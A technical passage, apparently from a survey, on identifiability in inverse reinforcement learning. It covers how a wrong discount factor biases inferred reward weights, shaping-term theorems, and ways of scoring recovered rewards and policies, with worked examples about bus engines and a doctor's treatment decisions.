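A delay of two steps separates the remaining candidates, because γ = 0.5 predicts treatment 89% of the time and γ = 0.70 predicts it 94% of the time. About 170 patients would be enough to detect the difference, and a delay of three or ten steps would require fewer. But data from only the five- and ten-step delays would barely distinguish γ = 0.5 from γ = 0.99, so the best delay to add depends on which candidates are left.

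With delays of one, two and five steps, only one discount factor fits. Let L₁ and L₂ be the log-odds at delays of one and two steps. Since the log-odds at five steps are zero,

L₁/L₂ = (γ − γ⁵)/(γ² − γ⁵) = 1 + 1/(γ + γ² + γ³)

The right-hand side falls as γ rises, so each ratio corresponds to a single γ. The ratio is 2.14 for γ = 0.5 and 1.65 for γ = 0.7.

The temperature λ has also dropped out, which matters because the earlier result depended heavily on λ = 0.1. With only the delays of one and five steps, a learner that didn't know λ could have kept γ = 0.99 by setting λ to 0.0044, since 0.020/0.0044 is also about 4.55. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that if only the temperature is wrong, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. That result takes the discount factor as given. When the learner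 infers γ from how strongly the expert responds to a shorter delay, a wrong λ can lead to a wrong γ.

Abbring and Daljord expect extra comparisons to help in general. Each comparison may have several solutions, but if the model is right, the true discount factor solves all of them.

### Which way the weights go wrong

When the expert treats half the time, the true ratio w_b/w_c is 1/γ_E^k, while the learner infers 1/γ_L^k. Dividing one by the other gives

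inferred ratio = true ratio × (γ_E/γ_L)^k

The learner therefore understates the weight on the delayed outcome if the discount factor it assumes is too high, and overstates the weight if the factor is too low. This is also true at any other treatment rate, because the inferred weight for observed log-odds L is w_b = (1 + λL)/(1 + γ_L^k), which falls as γ_L rises.

The error grows with the delay. With γ_E = 0.95 and γ_L = 0.99, the learner underestimates the ratio by 19% when the benefit arrives after five steps, and by a factor of about eight when it arrives after fifty.

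A wrong discount factor distorts the inferred weight of a delayed outcome, whether that outcome is good or bad. If a painkiller brings relief now and harm later, a learner whose γ_L is too high will infer that the doctor cares less about the harm than they do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses a similar trade-off in a simulated grid, where an agent can stop at a nearby waypoint for a reward of 1 or continue to a distant goal for a larger reward that the learner has to infer. Short-sighted agents tend to choose the waypoint. A learner that assumes such an agent is far-sighted has to explain the choice by inferring a low reward at the goal.

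Hao and colleagues report that most econometric studies of this kind fix the discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99, while studies that estimate it often get lower values. If the lower values are right for the people in the studies that fix it, those studies underestimate how much these people care about delayed outcomes.

The rule depends on one outcome arriving later than the other. If the side effects came after one step and the benefit after six, only the difference of five steps would affect the ratio. If both arrived together, γ wouldn't affect it. The simulated patients of Bica and colleagues are close to this second case. At every later visit, an extra treatment lowers the tumour volume by five times as much as it raises the side effects, in the simulation's units. Discounting shrinks both totals in the same proportion, so γ has no effect on the trade-off unless the treatment changes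 when the patient's record ends.

With three or more outcomes, the rule holds only for the ratio between two weights. Suppose an expert with γ_E = 0.9 puts a weight of one third on each of three outcomes, arriving now, after one step and after ten steps. A learner that is given choices between each pair and assumes γ_L = 0.95 infers weights of about 0.40, 0.37 and 0.23. The inferred weight on the outcome one step away is higher than the true weight, even though that outcome is delayed and the learner's discount factor is too high.

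The example also leaves out later decisions. Treating today may change the doctor's later choices, which also depend on γ. If so, the log-odds no longer depend on γ through just one power, and the direction of the error is harder to predict.

### When the weights or the discounting change with the delay

Varied delays helped because the same weights applied at every delay. If the weights can differ, γ = 0.99 fits again. With weights on the benefit of 0.73, 0.61 and 0.51 at delays of one, two and five steps, it predicts treatment 99%, 89% and 50% of the time. These weights describe a doctor who thinks the conditions with fast treatments are more serious, not one who is impatient. That is quite possible, since many fast-acting treatments are for emergencies.

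Abbring and Daljord explicitly state the corresponding assumption that the two cases the learner compares must have the same immediate payoff (or a known difference), so that only the future differs. They describe a 2018 study by Rossi in which drivers collected points towards a reward when they bought fuel, and bought fuel more often as their points accumulated. If a purchase itself is worth the same however many points a driver has, the increase reflects the shorter wait for the reward and so carries information about the discount factor. The inference would fail if the drivers with the most points were simply the ones who drove the most.

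Choices at a fourth delay can partly test whether the model's parameters stay the same across delays. If the first three delays give an estimate of γ = 0.5, we would expect the doctor to treat 43% of patients when the benefit takes ten steps. A very different rate would mean that the weights, temperature or discount factor changes with the delay. A rate of 43% wouldn't prove that they stay the same, because weights that vary freely with the delay can fit any record.

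Skalse and Abate give an example with an unrestricted reward, in which an agent can go from a start state to an end state either directly or through a middle state. Suppose the learner adds 99 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving it. At γ = 0.99 the changes cancel, because 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0, so the agent's behaviour gives no evidence against them. At γ = 0.95 they make the detour worth 4 more than before. Changes a thousand times larger would make it worth 4,000 more, which could outweigh everything else in the reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid this, but the restriction has to allow the true reward. Using two fixed weights restricts the reward in this way.

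The example also assumes that every step of delay reduces value by the same proportion. People are often present-biased, which economists commonly model by multiplying all later rewards by an extra factor β below 1. The benefit is then worth w_b·β·γ^k. If λ is unknown, γ can still be estimated from choices with different delays, but β and w_b appear only as a product. With β = 0.7, a learner that ignored present bias would underestimate w_b/w_c by 30%, even with the right γ.

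Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proves that a learner can separate present bias, ordinary discounting and reward when the problem has a known end and the expert's choice probabilities change as that end approaches. The proof covers experts who foresee their own future present bias.

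## What can be proved about which rewards are recoverable

In the treatment example, two discount factors could explain the same choices even though the reward had only two weights. Many more explanations are possible when the reward can take any value for every state and action. Theorems can establish how many because they assume that the learner knows the expert's policy and the transition probabilities exactly, so even unlimited data would not remove the ambiguity that remains. Below, n is the number of states and m is the number of actions, so an unrestricted reward is a list of nm numbers.

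### A deterministic expert

Suppose the expert always takes the best action, and the learner knows which action that is in every state. The rewards consistent with this policy are exactly those of the form

R(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) − g(s,a), summing over next states s′

Here v can be any function of the state. The gap g is zero for the expert's action and can be any nonnegative number for the other actions. To check this, we can move the discounted sum to the left-hand side, which then equals the value of taking action a and receiving v from the next state on. The right-hand side is v(s) − g(s,a), which is highest for the expert's action, where it equals v(s). So v is the expert's optimal value, and g(s,a) is what the expert would lose by taking action a once.

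Together, v and g contain n + n(m − 1) = nm free numbers, as many as the reward itself. Knowing the policy excludes some rewards but doesn't reduce how many numbers remain to be found. For example, a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other action fits the policy for any γ. Cao and colleagues also let the reward for the expert's action vary between states, but such a reward can fail to fit the policy. If the expert's action earns 0.01 per step in one state and 100 per step in another, almost any expert in the first state would give up the 0.01 to move to the second.

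### A softmax expert

A softmax expert's choice frequencies reveal the size of every gap, so only v remains unknown. In their Theorem 1, Cao and colleagues prove that, for given T, γ and λ, the rewards consistent with a policy π are

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

for any function v. Each v gives one reward, and v is the expert's value function under that reward.

One direction of the proof takes a line. The softmax formula is equivalent to λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and writing out Q and rearranging gives the formula with v = V. For the other direction, pick any v, compute R from the formula, and substitute both into the equation for the value of a state:

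λ log Σ exp( (R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)) / λ ) = λ log Σ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ) = v(s)

The last step holds because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. So v solves the equation, and it is the only solution because γ is below 1.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and m actions, the reward has nm numbers and the policy determines n(m − 1) of them, which leaves n free, one for each state. Any two rewards that produce the same policy differ by a shaping term, v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′), for some function v. Kang credits the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar with proving essentially the same result in 2002.

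An invented example, loosely based on Rust's work on bus engines, shows how different these rewards can be. Each month a bus company has an engine that is either new or worn. If the company keeps the engine, it will have a worn one next month, and if it replaces the engine, it will have a new one. The company replaces a new engine 10% of the time and a worn one 50% of the time. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, all four rewards below produce exactly these rates.

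| Reward | Keep new | Replace new | Keep worn | Replace worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 in both states | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Replacing always costs 3 | 0.65 | −3.00 | −1.55 | −3.00 |
| Replacing costs 3, with 1 back for a new engine | 2.55 | −2.00 | −0.65 | −3.00 |
| Keeping is always worth 0 | 0 | −1.67 | 0 | 0.53 |

In the second row, running a worn engine is expensive, and replacing it is even more expensive. In the last row, running a worn engine costs nothing, and the company gains from replacing it.

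The reward in the first row, λ log π, doesn't contain γ and fits the policy at every γ, because with v = 0 the discounted sum is zero. (Any other constant v only adds the same number to every reward.) So a single policy gives no information about the discount factor if the reward is unrestricted.

Cao and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a random problem of ten states and five actions, where 10 of the reward's 50 numbers can be chosen freely. They gave a learner the exact policy of an expert with γ = 0.95 and ran it from six random starting points. The learned rewards reproduced the expert's action probabilities with errors on the order of 0.0001, but they didn't match the true reward.

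### How linear features reduce the freedom

With a linear reward, the learner can't add any shaping term it likes, because the result has to be a weighted sum of the features. Kang states the general theorem that two rewards give the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term. For two weight vectors w and w′, this means that

(w − w′)·φ(s,a) = Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) Φ(s′)

for some function Φ of the state. The weights are therefore identifiable unless some combination of the features is itself a shaping term at that γ. Shaping terms fill only n of the nm dimensions, so with a handful of features an overlap would usually be a coincidence.

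Some overlaps, however, arise from the choice of features. A feature with the same value everywhere is a shaping term, so the learner can't find its weight. A less obvious case is a doctor's reward that includes both the tumour's volume now and its expected volume at the next visit. The first minus γ times the second is a shaping term, so the learner can add any multiple of (1, −γ) to the two weights, such as (1, −0.9) when γ = 0.9, without changing the policy. Leaving out one of the two volumes removes this ambiguity, but the recovered weights will be wrong if the doctor cares about both.

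Unique weights at each γ don't imply a unique γ. Suppose the bus company's reward is −c for replacing an engine, −d for keeping a worn one and 0 for keeping a new one. The two replacement rates give two equations, and their solution is

d = 2.20 and c = 2.20 + 1.61γ

Every γ can fit the observed rates, but each needs a different pair of weights. With the weights fitted at γ = 0, replacing an engine costs as much as running a worn one for a month, and with those fitted at γ = 0.9, it costs 1.66 times as much. If there were many more states than weights, a wrong γ would usually fail to reproduce all the rates, and methods for estimating γ use that misfit.

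### Other restrictions, and what happens if they are false

Instead of choosing features, many researchers assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. That supplies n numbers, exactly as many as are missing. If a₀ is the known action, the formula in Theorem 1 becomes

v(s) = R(s,a₀) − λ log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a₀) v(s′)

As Kang explains, this has the form of a value equation for someone who always takes a₀, and it has one solution. Once the learner has v, the formula gives every other reward.

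Kang calls the assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair. Every policy is compatible with every choice of known rewards, so the assumption never prevents a model from fitting, but it also can't be tested against the data. In the bus example, suppose the company gets 1 back when it trades in a new engine, as in the third row of the table. A learner that assumes a flat replacement cost of 3 gets the second row instead, and puts the cost of keeping a worn engine at 1.55 when it is really 0.65.

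The error in v is the discounted sum of the errors in the assumed rewards along the path where the expert always takes a₀, so it can reach 1/(1−γ) times the error in a single reward. In the example, an error of 1 in the cost of replacing a new engine becomes an error of 10 in the value of having one. An error that is the same in every state is harmless because it only shifts all rewards by a constant.

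The assumption that one action's reward is known is easiest to defend when the expert can leave. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. In that study, the action with the known reward is to stop reading, which has a reward of zero.

Another common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. Theorem 1 must then give the same reward for every action, so for any two actions a and b

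λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = γ Σ [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,b)] v(s′)

These give at most n(m − 1) independent equations in n unknowns. With three or more actions, most policies would violate them, so the data can contradict this restriction. Cao and colleagues prove that, if a solution exists, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when constants are the only functions of the next state whose average, in every state, is the same for every action. This condition fails, for example, if the process always alternates between two groups of states. Adding 1 to the reward throughout the first group and subtracting 1/γ throughout the second would then leave behaviour unchanged.

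The restriction to state-only rewards doesn't reveal the discount factor either. The equations contain γ and v only as a product. If v solves them at the expert's γ_E, then v multiplied by γ_E/γ_L solves them at γ_L. Putting this back into Theorem 1 gives, up to a constant,

inferred R(s) = true R(s) + (γ_E/γ_L − 1) V(s)

where V is the expert's value function. A learner whose γ_L is too low therefore treats a state that leads to good things as if it were good in itself. If γ_L is too high, the learner subtracts part of the state's value. With γ_E = 0.95 and γ_L = 0.99 it subtracts only 4% of V, but V can be 20 times as large as a single reward, so the error can be as large as 80% of that reward.

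The guarantee for adversarial IRL requires the reward to depend only on the state. Kang shows that the guarantee also requires deterministic transitions, sufficiently connected states, and training that reaches the exact optimum.

Ng and Russell's penalty assumes that the true reward is sparse. This assumption can single out the true reward only if that reward has more zeros than shaping alone can produce. With n free numbers, a learner can usually set n of the rewards to zero whatever the true reward is. For example, the last row of the bus table has two zeros, and so does a reward under which replacing is always worth 0, keeping a worn engine 1.45 and keeping a new one 3.65. Both fit perfectly, so sparsity gives no reason to choose between them. If the true reward has few zeros, the learner will report zeros that it doesn't have.

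### Two experts with different discount factors

A second expert with the same reward and a different discount factor can supply the missing numbers. Let π̃, γ̃ and ṽ be the second expert's policy, discount factor and value function. Theorem 1 has to give the same reward for both experts, so

λ log( π(a|s) / π̃(a|s) ) = ṽ(s) − v(s) + Σ T(s′|s,a) [γv(s′) − γ̃ṽ(s′)]

This is a system of nm linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of v and ṽ. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions w and w̃ that satisfy

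w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T(s′|s,a) w̃(s′) for every state and action

Suitable pairs of constants always satisfy this, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that the two policies identify the reward up to a constant if no other pair satisfies this. The system's matrix must therefore have rank 2n − 1. The theorem also covers experts who face different transitions, with or without different discount factors.

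When only the discount factors differ, the rank condition simplifies. Define u = γw − γ̃w̃. The equation above becomes

w(s) − w̃(s) = Σ T(s′|s,a) u(s′)

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so neither does the average of u over next states. If only constant functions u have this property, then w and w̃ are constant too, and the theorem applies. This is the same condition as for state-only rewards, and the values of γ and γ̃ don't affect it as long as they differ.

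The bus example meets the condition, because keeping an engine leads to a worn one and replacing it leads to a new one. Suppose the second row of the table is the true reward, and another company shares it but has γ̃ = 0. This company ignores next month, so its choices show the immediate rewards directly. It replaces only 19% of worn engines and 2.5% of new ones. Comparing the two companies' choices shows that a new engine next month is worth 1.45 to the first company after discounting. The comparison gives the same figure for new and worn engines, which provides a check on the assumption that the companies share a reward. That assumption is the theorem's weak point in practice, since two doctors who discount the future differently may well have different priorities too.

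Cao and colleagues repeated their ten-state test, adding a second policy from an expert with γ̃ = 0.25. From the same six starting points, the learner recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller than before. The learner again knew the policies exactly, so the remaining error came from the numerical search.

#### When the second expert adds nothing

If actions don't affect transitions, every function u meets the requirement and the condition fails completely. Each expert then chooses based only on immediate rewards, so experts with different discount factors behave identically. The learner can find out, without knowing γ, how much better one action is than another in the same state, but it can't compare rewards across states.

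Partial failures are more common. A patient's age affects what happens next, but treatment doesn't affect age, so any function of age alone has the same average at the next visit whatever the doctor does. We therefore can't learn how the level of the reward depends on age, whatever set of discount factors we use. This doesn't matter for predicting treatment decisions, but it does matter for finding out whether the doctor regards older patients as worse off.

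Cao and colleagues also show that two discount factors suffice when the reward is quadratic and the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise. This result also requires an action that shifts the average next state.

#### Sensitivity to estimation error

With real data the learner has only estimates of the policies and transitions. Cao and colleagues note that the answer is then only as stable as the linear system. The simplified form shows one source of trouble. The equations give the combinations U = γv − γ̃ṽ and D = v − ṽ, up to constants, and the learner then computes

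v = (U − γ̃D) / (γ − γ̃)

Dividing by a small difference between discount factors magnifies any error in U and D. The error grows 1.4 times for discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25, and 100 times for 0.95 and 0.94.

In the bus example, a second company with γ̃ = 0.89 instead of 0 would replace 49.7% of worn engines, compared with 50% for the first company. Even with 50,000 decisions about worn engines from each company, the standard error of the difference would be as large as the difference. A similar problem arises when actions affect transitions only slightly, because the learner has to infer U from small differences between actions.

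When a task has a known end, one expert can be enough to identify the reward. As the end approaches, the expert has fewer steps left to plan for, so the policy changes while the reward stays the same. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues, show that these changes can identify the reward up to a constant if the learner knows the final payoff and the discount factor. For deterministic transitions, this holds if the expert can stay put in the starting state and can reach every other state within d steps, and the problem lasts at least d + 1 steps.

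### Experts who don't discount exponentially

All of these theorems assume that each step of delay reduces value by the same proportion. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) replaces γ^t with any discount function d(t) that starts at 1 and stays between 0 and 1. It focuses on hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which many behavioural scientists think describes people better than exponential discounting does. The total of an endless stream of rewards can be infinite under hyperbolic discounting, so the paper covers only problems that end within a fixed number of steps.

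An expert's preferences can change just because time passes, unless the expert discounts exponentially. In an example from the paper, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home, worth 0.

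Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of expert. A resolute expert keeps to the original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A naive expert replans at each step without foreseeing the change, so it buys the membership but goes home. A sophisticated expert foresees the change, so it doesn't buy the membership.

The same reward and discount function lead to three different records, so a learner has to know which kind of expert it is observing. If it observes the naive expert, assumes exponential discounting and sets the reward for going home to 0, it has to conclude that buying a membership has a zero or positive reward.

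For softmax versions of the naive and sophisticated experts, Skalse and Abate prove a counterpart of Theorem 1, in which the policy again leaves one free number per state. The shaping terms have no simple formula, and the learner has to compute them by working backwards from the end of the problem. Skalse and Abate leave the exact characterisation for the resolute expert open, because that expert's policy can depend on time as well as state.

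They also ask what happens when a reward is inferred under the expert's own discount function, d₁, and then used to plan with another, d₂. A designer might do this to help a person who discounts hyperbolically act more consistently. As in their earlier example of a detour, some changes to the reward cancel under d₁ but not under d₂. Suppose one action gains an extra reward of 1 now and the other gains an extra 4 after three steps. For a hyperbolic expert with k = 1, the two changes balance, because the 4 is worth 1 now. With γ = 0.9, the 4 is worth 2.9 now, so the changes favor the second action.

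Skalse and Abate use such changes to prove that, whenever d₁ and d₂ differ at some delay that fits within the problem, there are transitions under which the expert's policy doesn't determine what to do under d₂. A second theorem extends this to almost all transitions, as long as the expert's action affects the chance of reaching at least one non-final state and d₁ and d₂ differ after one step. Both theorems also apply when d₁ and d₂ are exponential with different discount factors. So even with the correct γ_E, a learner can infer a reward that fits the expert's policy perfectly and still recommend the wrong policy at another γ.

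Both theorems allow any reward, and known features with fixed weights may again rule out the changes. The theorems also concern a learner that knows the expert's discount function and changes it afterwards, so they don't measure the error of a learner that had the wrong function from the start.

### Predictions under new transitions

Changing the transitions causes the same difficulty as changing the discount factor. Suppose the bus company's supplier starts delivering engines that are already worn. Whatever the company does, next month's engine will be worn, so only immediate rewards affect its choice. The four rewards in the table all fit the old data perfectly, but they now predict that the company will replace a worn engine 50%, 19%, 9% and 63% of the time.

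The rewards differ by v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′), where T gives the old transition probabilities. With new probabilities T′, this difference is no longer a shaping term. It equals a shaping term for T′ plus γ Σ [T′(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a)] v(s′), which depends on the action and so changes behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a shaping term computed from the state the expert actually reaches would leave optimal behaviour unchanged under any transitions. But a learner that stores one number for each state and action has already averaged that term over the old transitions.

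The reward λ log π is an extreme case. Under any new transitions or discount factor, v = 0 still solves the value equation, so the predicted policy is always the expert's old one.

Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits. Rawat and Rust cite econometric results that show this, and the shaping formula explains why in three cases where the transitions and γ stay the same.

The first is a comparison between fixed policies. Under any policy, the shaping terms at successive steps cancel and leave only v at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. So under all four rewards in the table, always keeping is worth 14.5 more than always replacing when the engine starts out worn. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) derives valid confidence intervals for such comparisons, using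 λ log π in place of the unknown reward.

The second case is a known change in the reward itself. If a subsidy adds 1 to the reward for replacing an engine, in units where λ = 1, all four rewards lead to the forecast that the company will replace 67% of worn engines instead of 50%. The third case is the removal of an action, because shaping terms don't affect the choice among the remaining actions.

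These predictions still depend on γ, which van der Laan and colleagues treat as known. Setting γ to 0.5 changes the forecast with the subsidy only slightly, from 67% to 69%, but reduces the advantage of always keeping over always replacing from 14.5 to 1.6.

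## How recovered weights and policies are scored

In a simulation, researchers choose the expert's reward, so they can compare the recovered reward with the true one. With a real expert, they have only a record of choices. The table lists four kinds of score and what each one requires.

| Score | What it measures | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight error | Distance between the recovered weights and the true ones | The true weights, and a common scale |
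| Cumulative reward | True reward that the recovered policy collects when it runs | The true reward and a simulator |
| Action agreement | Share of decisions on which the policy picks the expert's action | Choices held back from the learner |
| Performance after a change | Either of the last two, in a new environment | The true reward and a simulator of the new environment, or the expert's choices there |

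Weight error means little unless the true and recovered weights are on the same scale. Suppose the true weights are −0.7 on the tumour and −0.3 on side effects. A learner that returns −7 and −3 has the doctor's priorities right but is 6.9 away from the true weights, while one that returns −0.3 and −0.7 has the priorities backwards and is only 0.57 away. Rescaling each set so that its absolute values add up to 1 changes the errors to 0 and 0.57. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that two rewards can be far apart and rank all policies identically, or close together and rank them in opposite orders. Other adjustments depend on what can be learned from the data. *DIML* (2026), which infers the incentives behind the behaviour of several interacting agents, scores only differences between payoffs, because its data contain no information about a constant added to every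 action's payoff.

Researchers measure cumulative reward by running the recovered policy many times and averaging the totals. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) warns that a single run can mislead, for example if it starts from the same random seed as one of the demonstrations. Arora and Doshi define inverse learning error as the expert policy's value minus the recovered policy's value, both under the true reward. They prefer this measure to comparing rewards or actions directly. It is zero whenever both policies are optimal, even if they act differently.

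Of these scores, only action agreement works on an ordinary record of a real expert's decisions. Its value depends on how the matches are averaged. Bica and colleagues compute the share of matching actions for each patient and then average over patients. If a policy disagrees with the expert at both visits of one patient and agrees at all 18 visits of another, this method gives 50%, while pooling the 20 visits gives 90%.

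### High agreement with no reward, and the reverse

Suppose a task has 20 decisions, but only one affects the reward. The right choice there earns 10 points and the wrong one earns none. A policy that gets only that decision wrong agrees with the expert 95% of the time but earns nothing, while one that gets it right but errs on 8 others agrees 60% of the time and earns all 10 points. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) warns that wrong actions at critical points can be disastrous for reward while barely affecting the share of matching states.

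A standard identity shows where the two scores part. If the expert is optimal, the value that a policy loses is

V(expert) − V(policy) = E[ Σ γ^t g(s_t,a_t) ], averaging over the policy's own trajectories

where g(s,a) is, as before, what the expert would lose by taking action a once. Action agreement counts every departure from the expert's action as one error, whatever it costs. Cumulative reward counts each departure at its cost g, in the states that the policy itself reaches.

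Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, report gaps almost as large as the invented ones. Their agents search small grids for squares with high rewards, choosing from five actions at each step. For an optimal expert, one method inferred a reward that led to 98.1% of the maximum reward, but predicted only 25.7% of the expert's actions in new grids with the same rewards and different walls. Another method inferred a reward that led to only 2.6% of the maximum, but predicted 72.4% of the actions.

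The reward and action figures aren't quite comparable, because the reward figures come from planning optimally with the inferred reward, while the action figures use each method's own planner. The second method trained its planner and reward together from scratch, so nothing forced the reward to have its usual meaning. For example, a planner that minimises the negative of the true reward makes the same predictions as one that maximises the true reward. Shah and colleagues also note that many squares have several equally good moves, which makes high agreement difficult.

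### The ceiling set by a noisy expert

Suppose a doctor with two options picks the better one 80% of the time in every state. A greedy policy, which always picks the better action, agrees with the doctor 80% of the time, and no policy can do better without knowing the doctor's random choices in advance. An exact copy of the doctor's probabilities does worse. It agrees when both pick the better action and when both pick the worse one, which happens with probability

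0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A perfect model of the doctor can therefore score 68%, while a model that ignores the noise can score 80%. To interpret an agreement score, we need to know its ceiling, which is the probability of the expert's most likely action, averaged over the test states. Researchers can compute this ceiling in a simulation, but for a real expert they can only estimate it, for example from how often the expert treats similar patients differently.

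The ceiling can also change with the expert's discount factor. In the treatment example, suppose the benefit has weight 0.7 and arrives after one step, and the side effects have weight 0.3. With λ = 0.1, a softmax doctor treats 98% of the time at γ_E = 0.99 but only 62% of the time at γ_E = 0.5. A greedy policy that is right about both doctors would score 98% and 62%, so the lower score wouldn't mean that short-sighted doctors are harder to learn from.

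Scoring a model by the average log-probability it gives to the recorded actions avoids this problem, because an exact copy of the expert gets the highest score in expectation. For the doctor who chooses the better action 80% of the time, an exact copy scores −0.50 per decision, a model that gives the better action 99% probability scores −0.93, and a fully greedy policy scores minus infinity. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes a related measure, the divergence between two softmax policies, as a stricter test than matching the best action but a weaker one than matching the whole reward.

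### How much reward a given disagreement can cost

Although agreement doesn't determine the lost reward, it does limit it. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves a bound that, for two deterministic policies, becomes

|V(policy) − V(expert)| ≤ 2R_max/(1−γ)² × (share of decisions on which they disagree)

where no single reward exceeds R_max in absolute value. (For random policies, the share becomes the average total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities.)

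One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because a policy that disagrees with the expert on a share ε of decisions has a discounted total of ε/(1−γ) disagreements. The other arises because a single wrong action can lead to states that the expert never visited, where the policy may earn −R_max forever instead of R_max, a loss of 2R_max/(1−γ).

Suppose a driver earns 1 point for every step on the road. One wrong turn puts the car in a ditch, where the driver earns −1 on that step and every later one. The expert never makes the wrong turn, and the recovered policy makes it 1% of the time.

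| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's value | 2 | 100 |
| Largest possible loss | 4 | 200 |
| Bound on the loss at 1% disagreement | 0.08 | 200 |
| Actual loss in this example | 0.08 | 100 |

At γ = 0.5, 99% agreement with the expert limits the loss to 2% of the largest possible loss. At γ = 0.99, the same agreement guarantees nothing, and in this example the policy loses everything the expert earned. In general, the bound is a fraction ε/(1−γ) of the largest possible loss, where ε is the disagreement and 1/(1−γ) is the planning horizon.

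Mistakes do less damage in most tasks than in this one. If the car can get back on the road within a few steps, each mistake loses reward only during those steps, and the total loss grows with 1/(1−γ) instead of its square. However, in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) use a three-state example to prove that the square is unavoidable in the worst case. They also show that the bound grows only with 1/(1−γ) for methods that match how often the expert takes each action in each state. These methods account for the states the policy reaches through its own mistakes, which a test on the expert's states can't do.

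The bound uses a discounted share of disagreements. At γ = 0.5, the first decision carries half the weight and the first three carry 88%, while at γ = 0.99 the first decision carries 1%. An ordinary agreement score counts early and late decisions equally, so it can't be used directly in the bound. For example, a policy that agrees 95% of the time over 20 visits but always errs at the first has a discounted disagreement of about 50% at γ = 0.5.

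### Why neither main score shows that the weights are right

In the treatment example, discount factors of 0.99 and 0.5 led to very different weights but the same treatment rate. If the doctor's discount factor is 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.5, the learner recovers the wrong weights, but its policy collects the same cumulative reward as the doctor's and agrees with the doctor as often as an exact copy would.

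Low scores don't prove that the weights are wrong either. A learner may have the right weights but fail to find a good policy for them, perhaps because its model of the transitions is poor. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this a false negative when a reward is tested by running a policy. In their example of a false positive, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learner infers that C is better than B. The agent correctly goes to A until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C, the user's least favourite state.

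A test in a changed environment can expose such errors. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures regret in a target environment with its own transitions and discount factor. Regret is the value of the best policy in that environment minus the value of the policy the learner recommends. If the expert has also acted in the new environment, action agreement can be used instead of regret. In the treatment example, shortening the delay to one step would expose the wrong weights, but lengthening it to ten steps would barely do so. Passing the test is therefore informative only if a wrong reward would have failed it.

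Gleave and colleagues tested adversarial IRL in a maze where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.19, and the policy that adversarial IRL trained alongside its reward scored −5.05. A policy trained from scratch on that learned reward scored −30.7 in the same maze. With the wall moved, a policy trained on the learned reward scored −29.0, compared with −6.59 for one trained on the true reward. These figures are for the version whose reward depends on both state and action, but the state-only version also did badly. The learned reward apparently worked only along the paths taken by the policy trained alongside it.

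### Distances between reward functions

When researchers know the true reward, they can also compare it with the learned one without training a policy. The EPIC distance of Gleave and colleagues first removes differences due to shaping terms. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1−ρ)/2). Rewards that differ only in shaping and scale have a distance of 0, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

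The measured distance between two rewards depends on which transitions are used to compare them. In a maze task, Gleave and colleagues built a reward that equals the true one except near a rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on the expert's transitions and 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random transitions.

EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so it suits rewards meant for unknown environments. The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues use both those probabilities and γ. They also treat two rewards as equal if the rewards differ only in how they divide an action's average reward among the possible next states. A STARC distance gives an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case regret in that environment. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of regret,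 although Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound under a different definition.

Because STARC depends on γ, two fixed rewards can be equivalent at one discount factor and different at another. The four bus-company rewards have a STARC distance of 0 from one another at γ = 0.9, but positive distances at γ = 0.5. A distance of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the learner has recovered the company's actual costs.

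### What has to accompany a score

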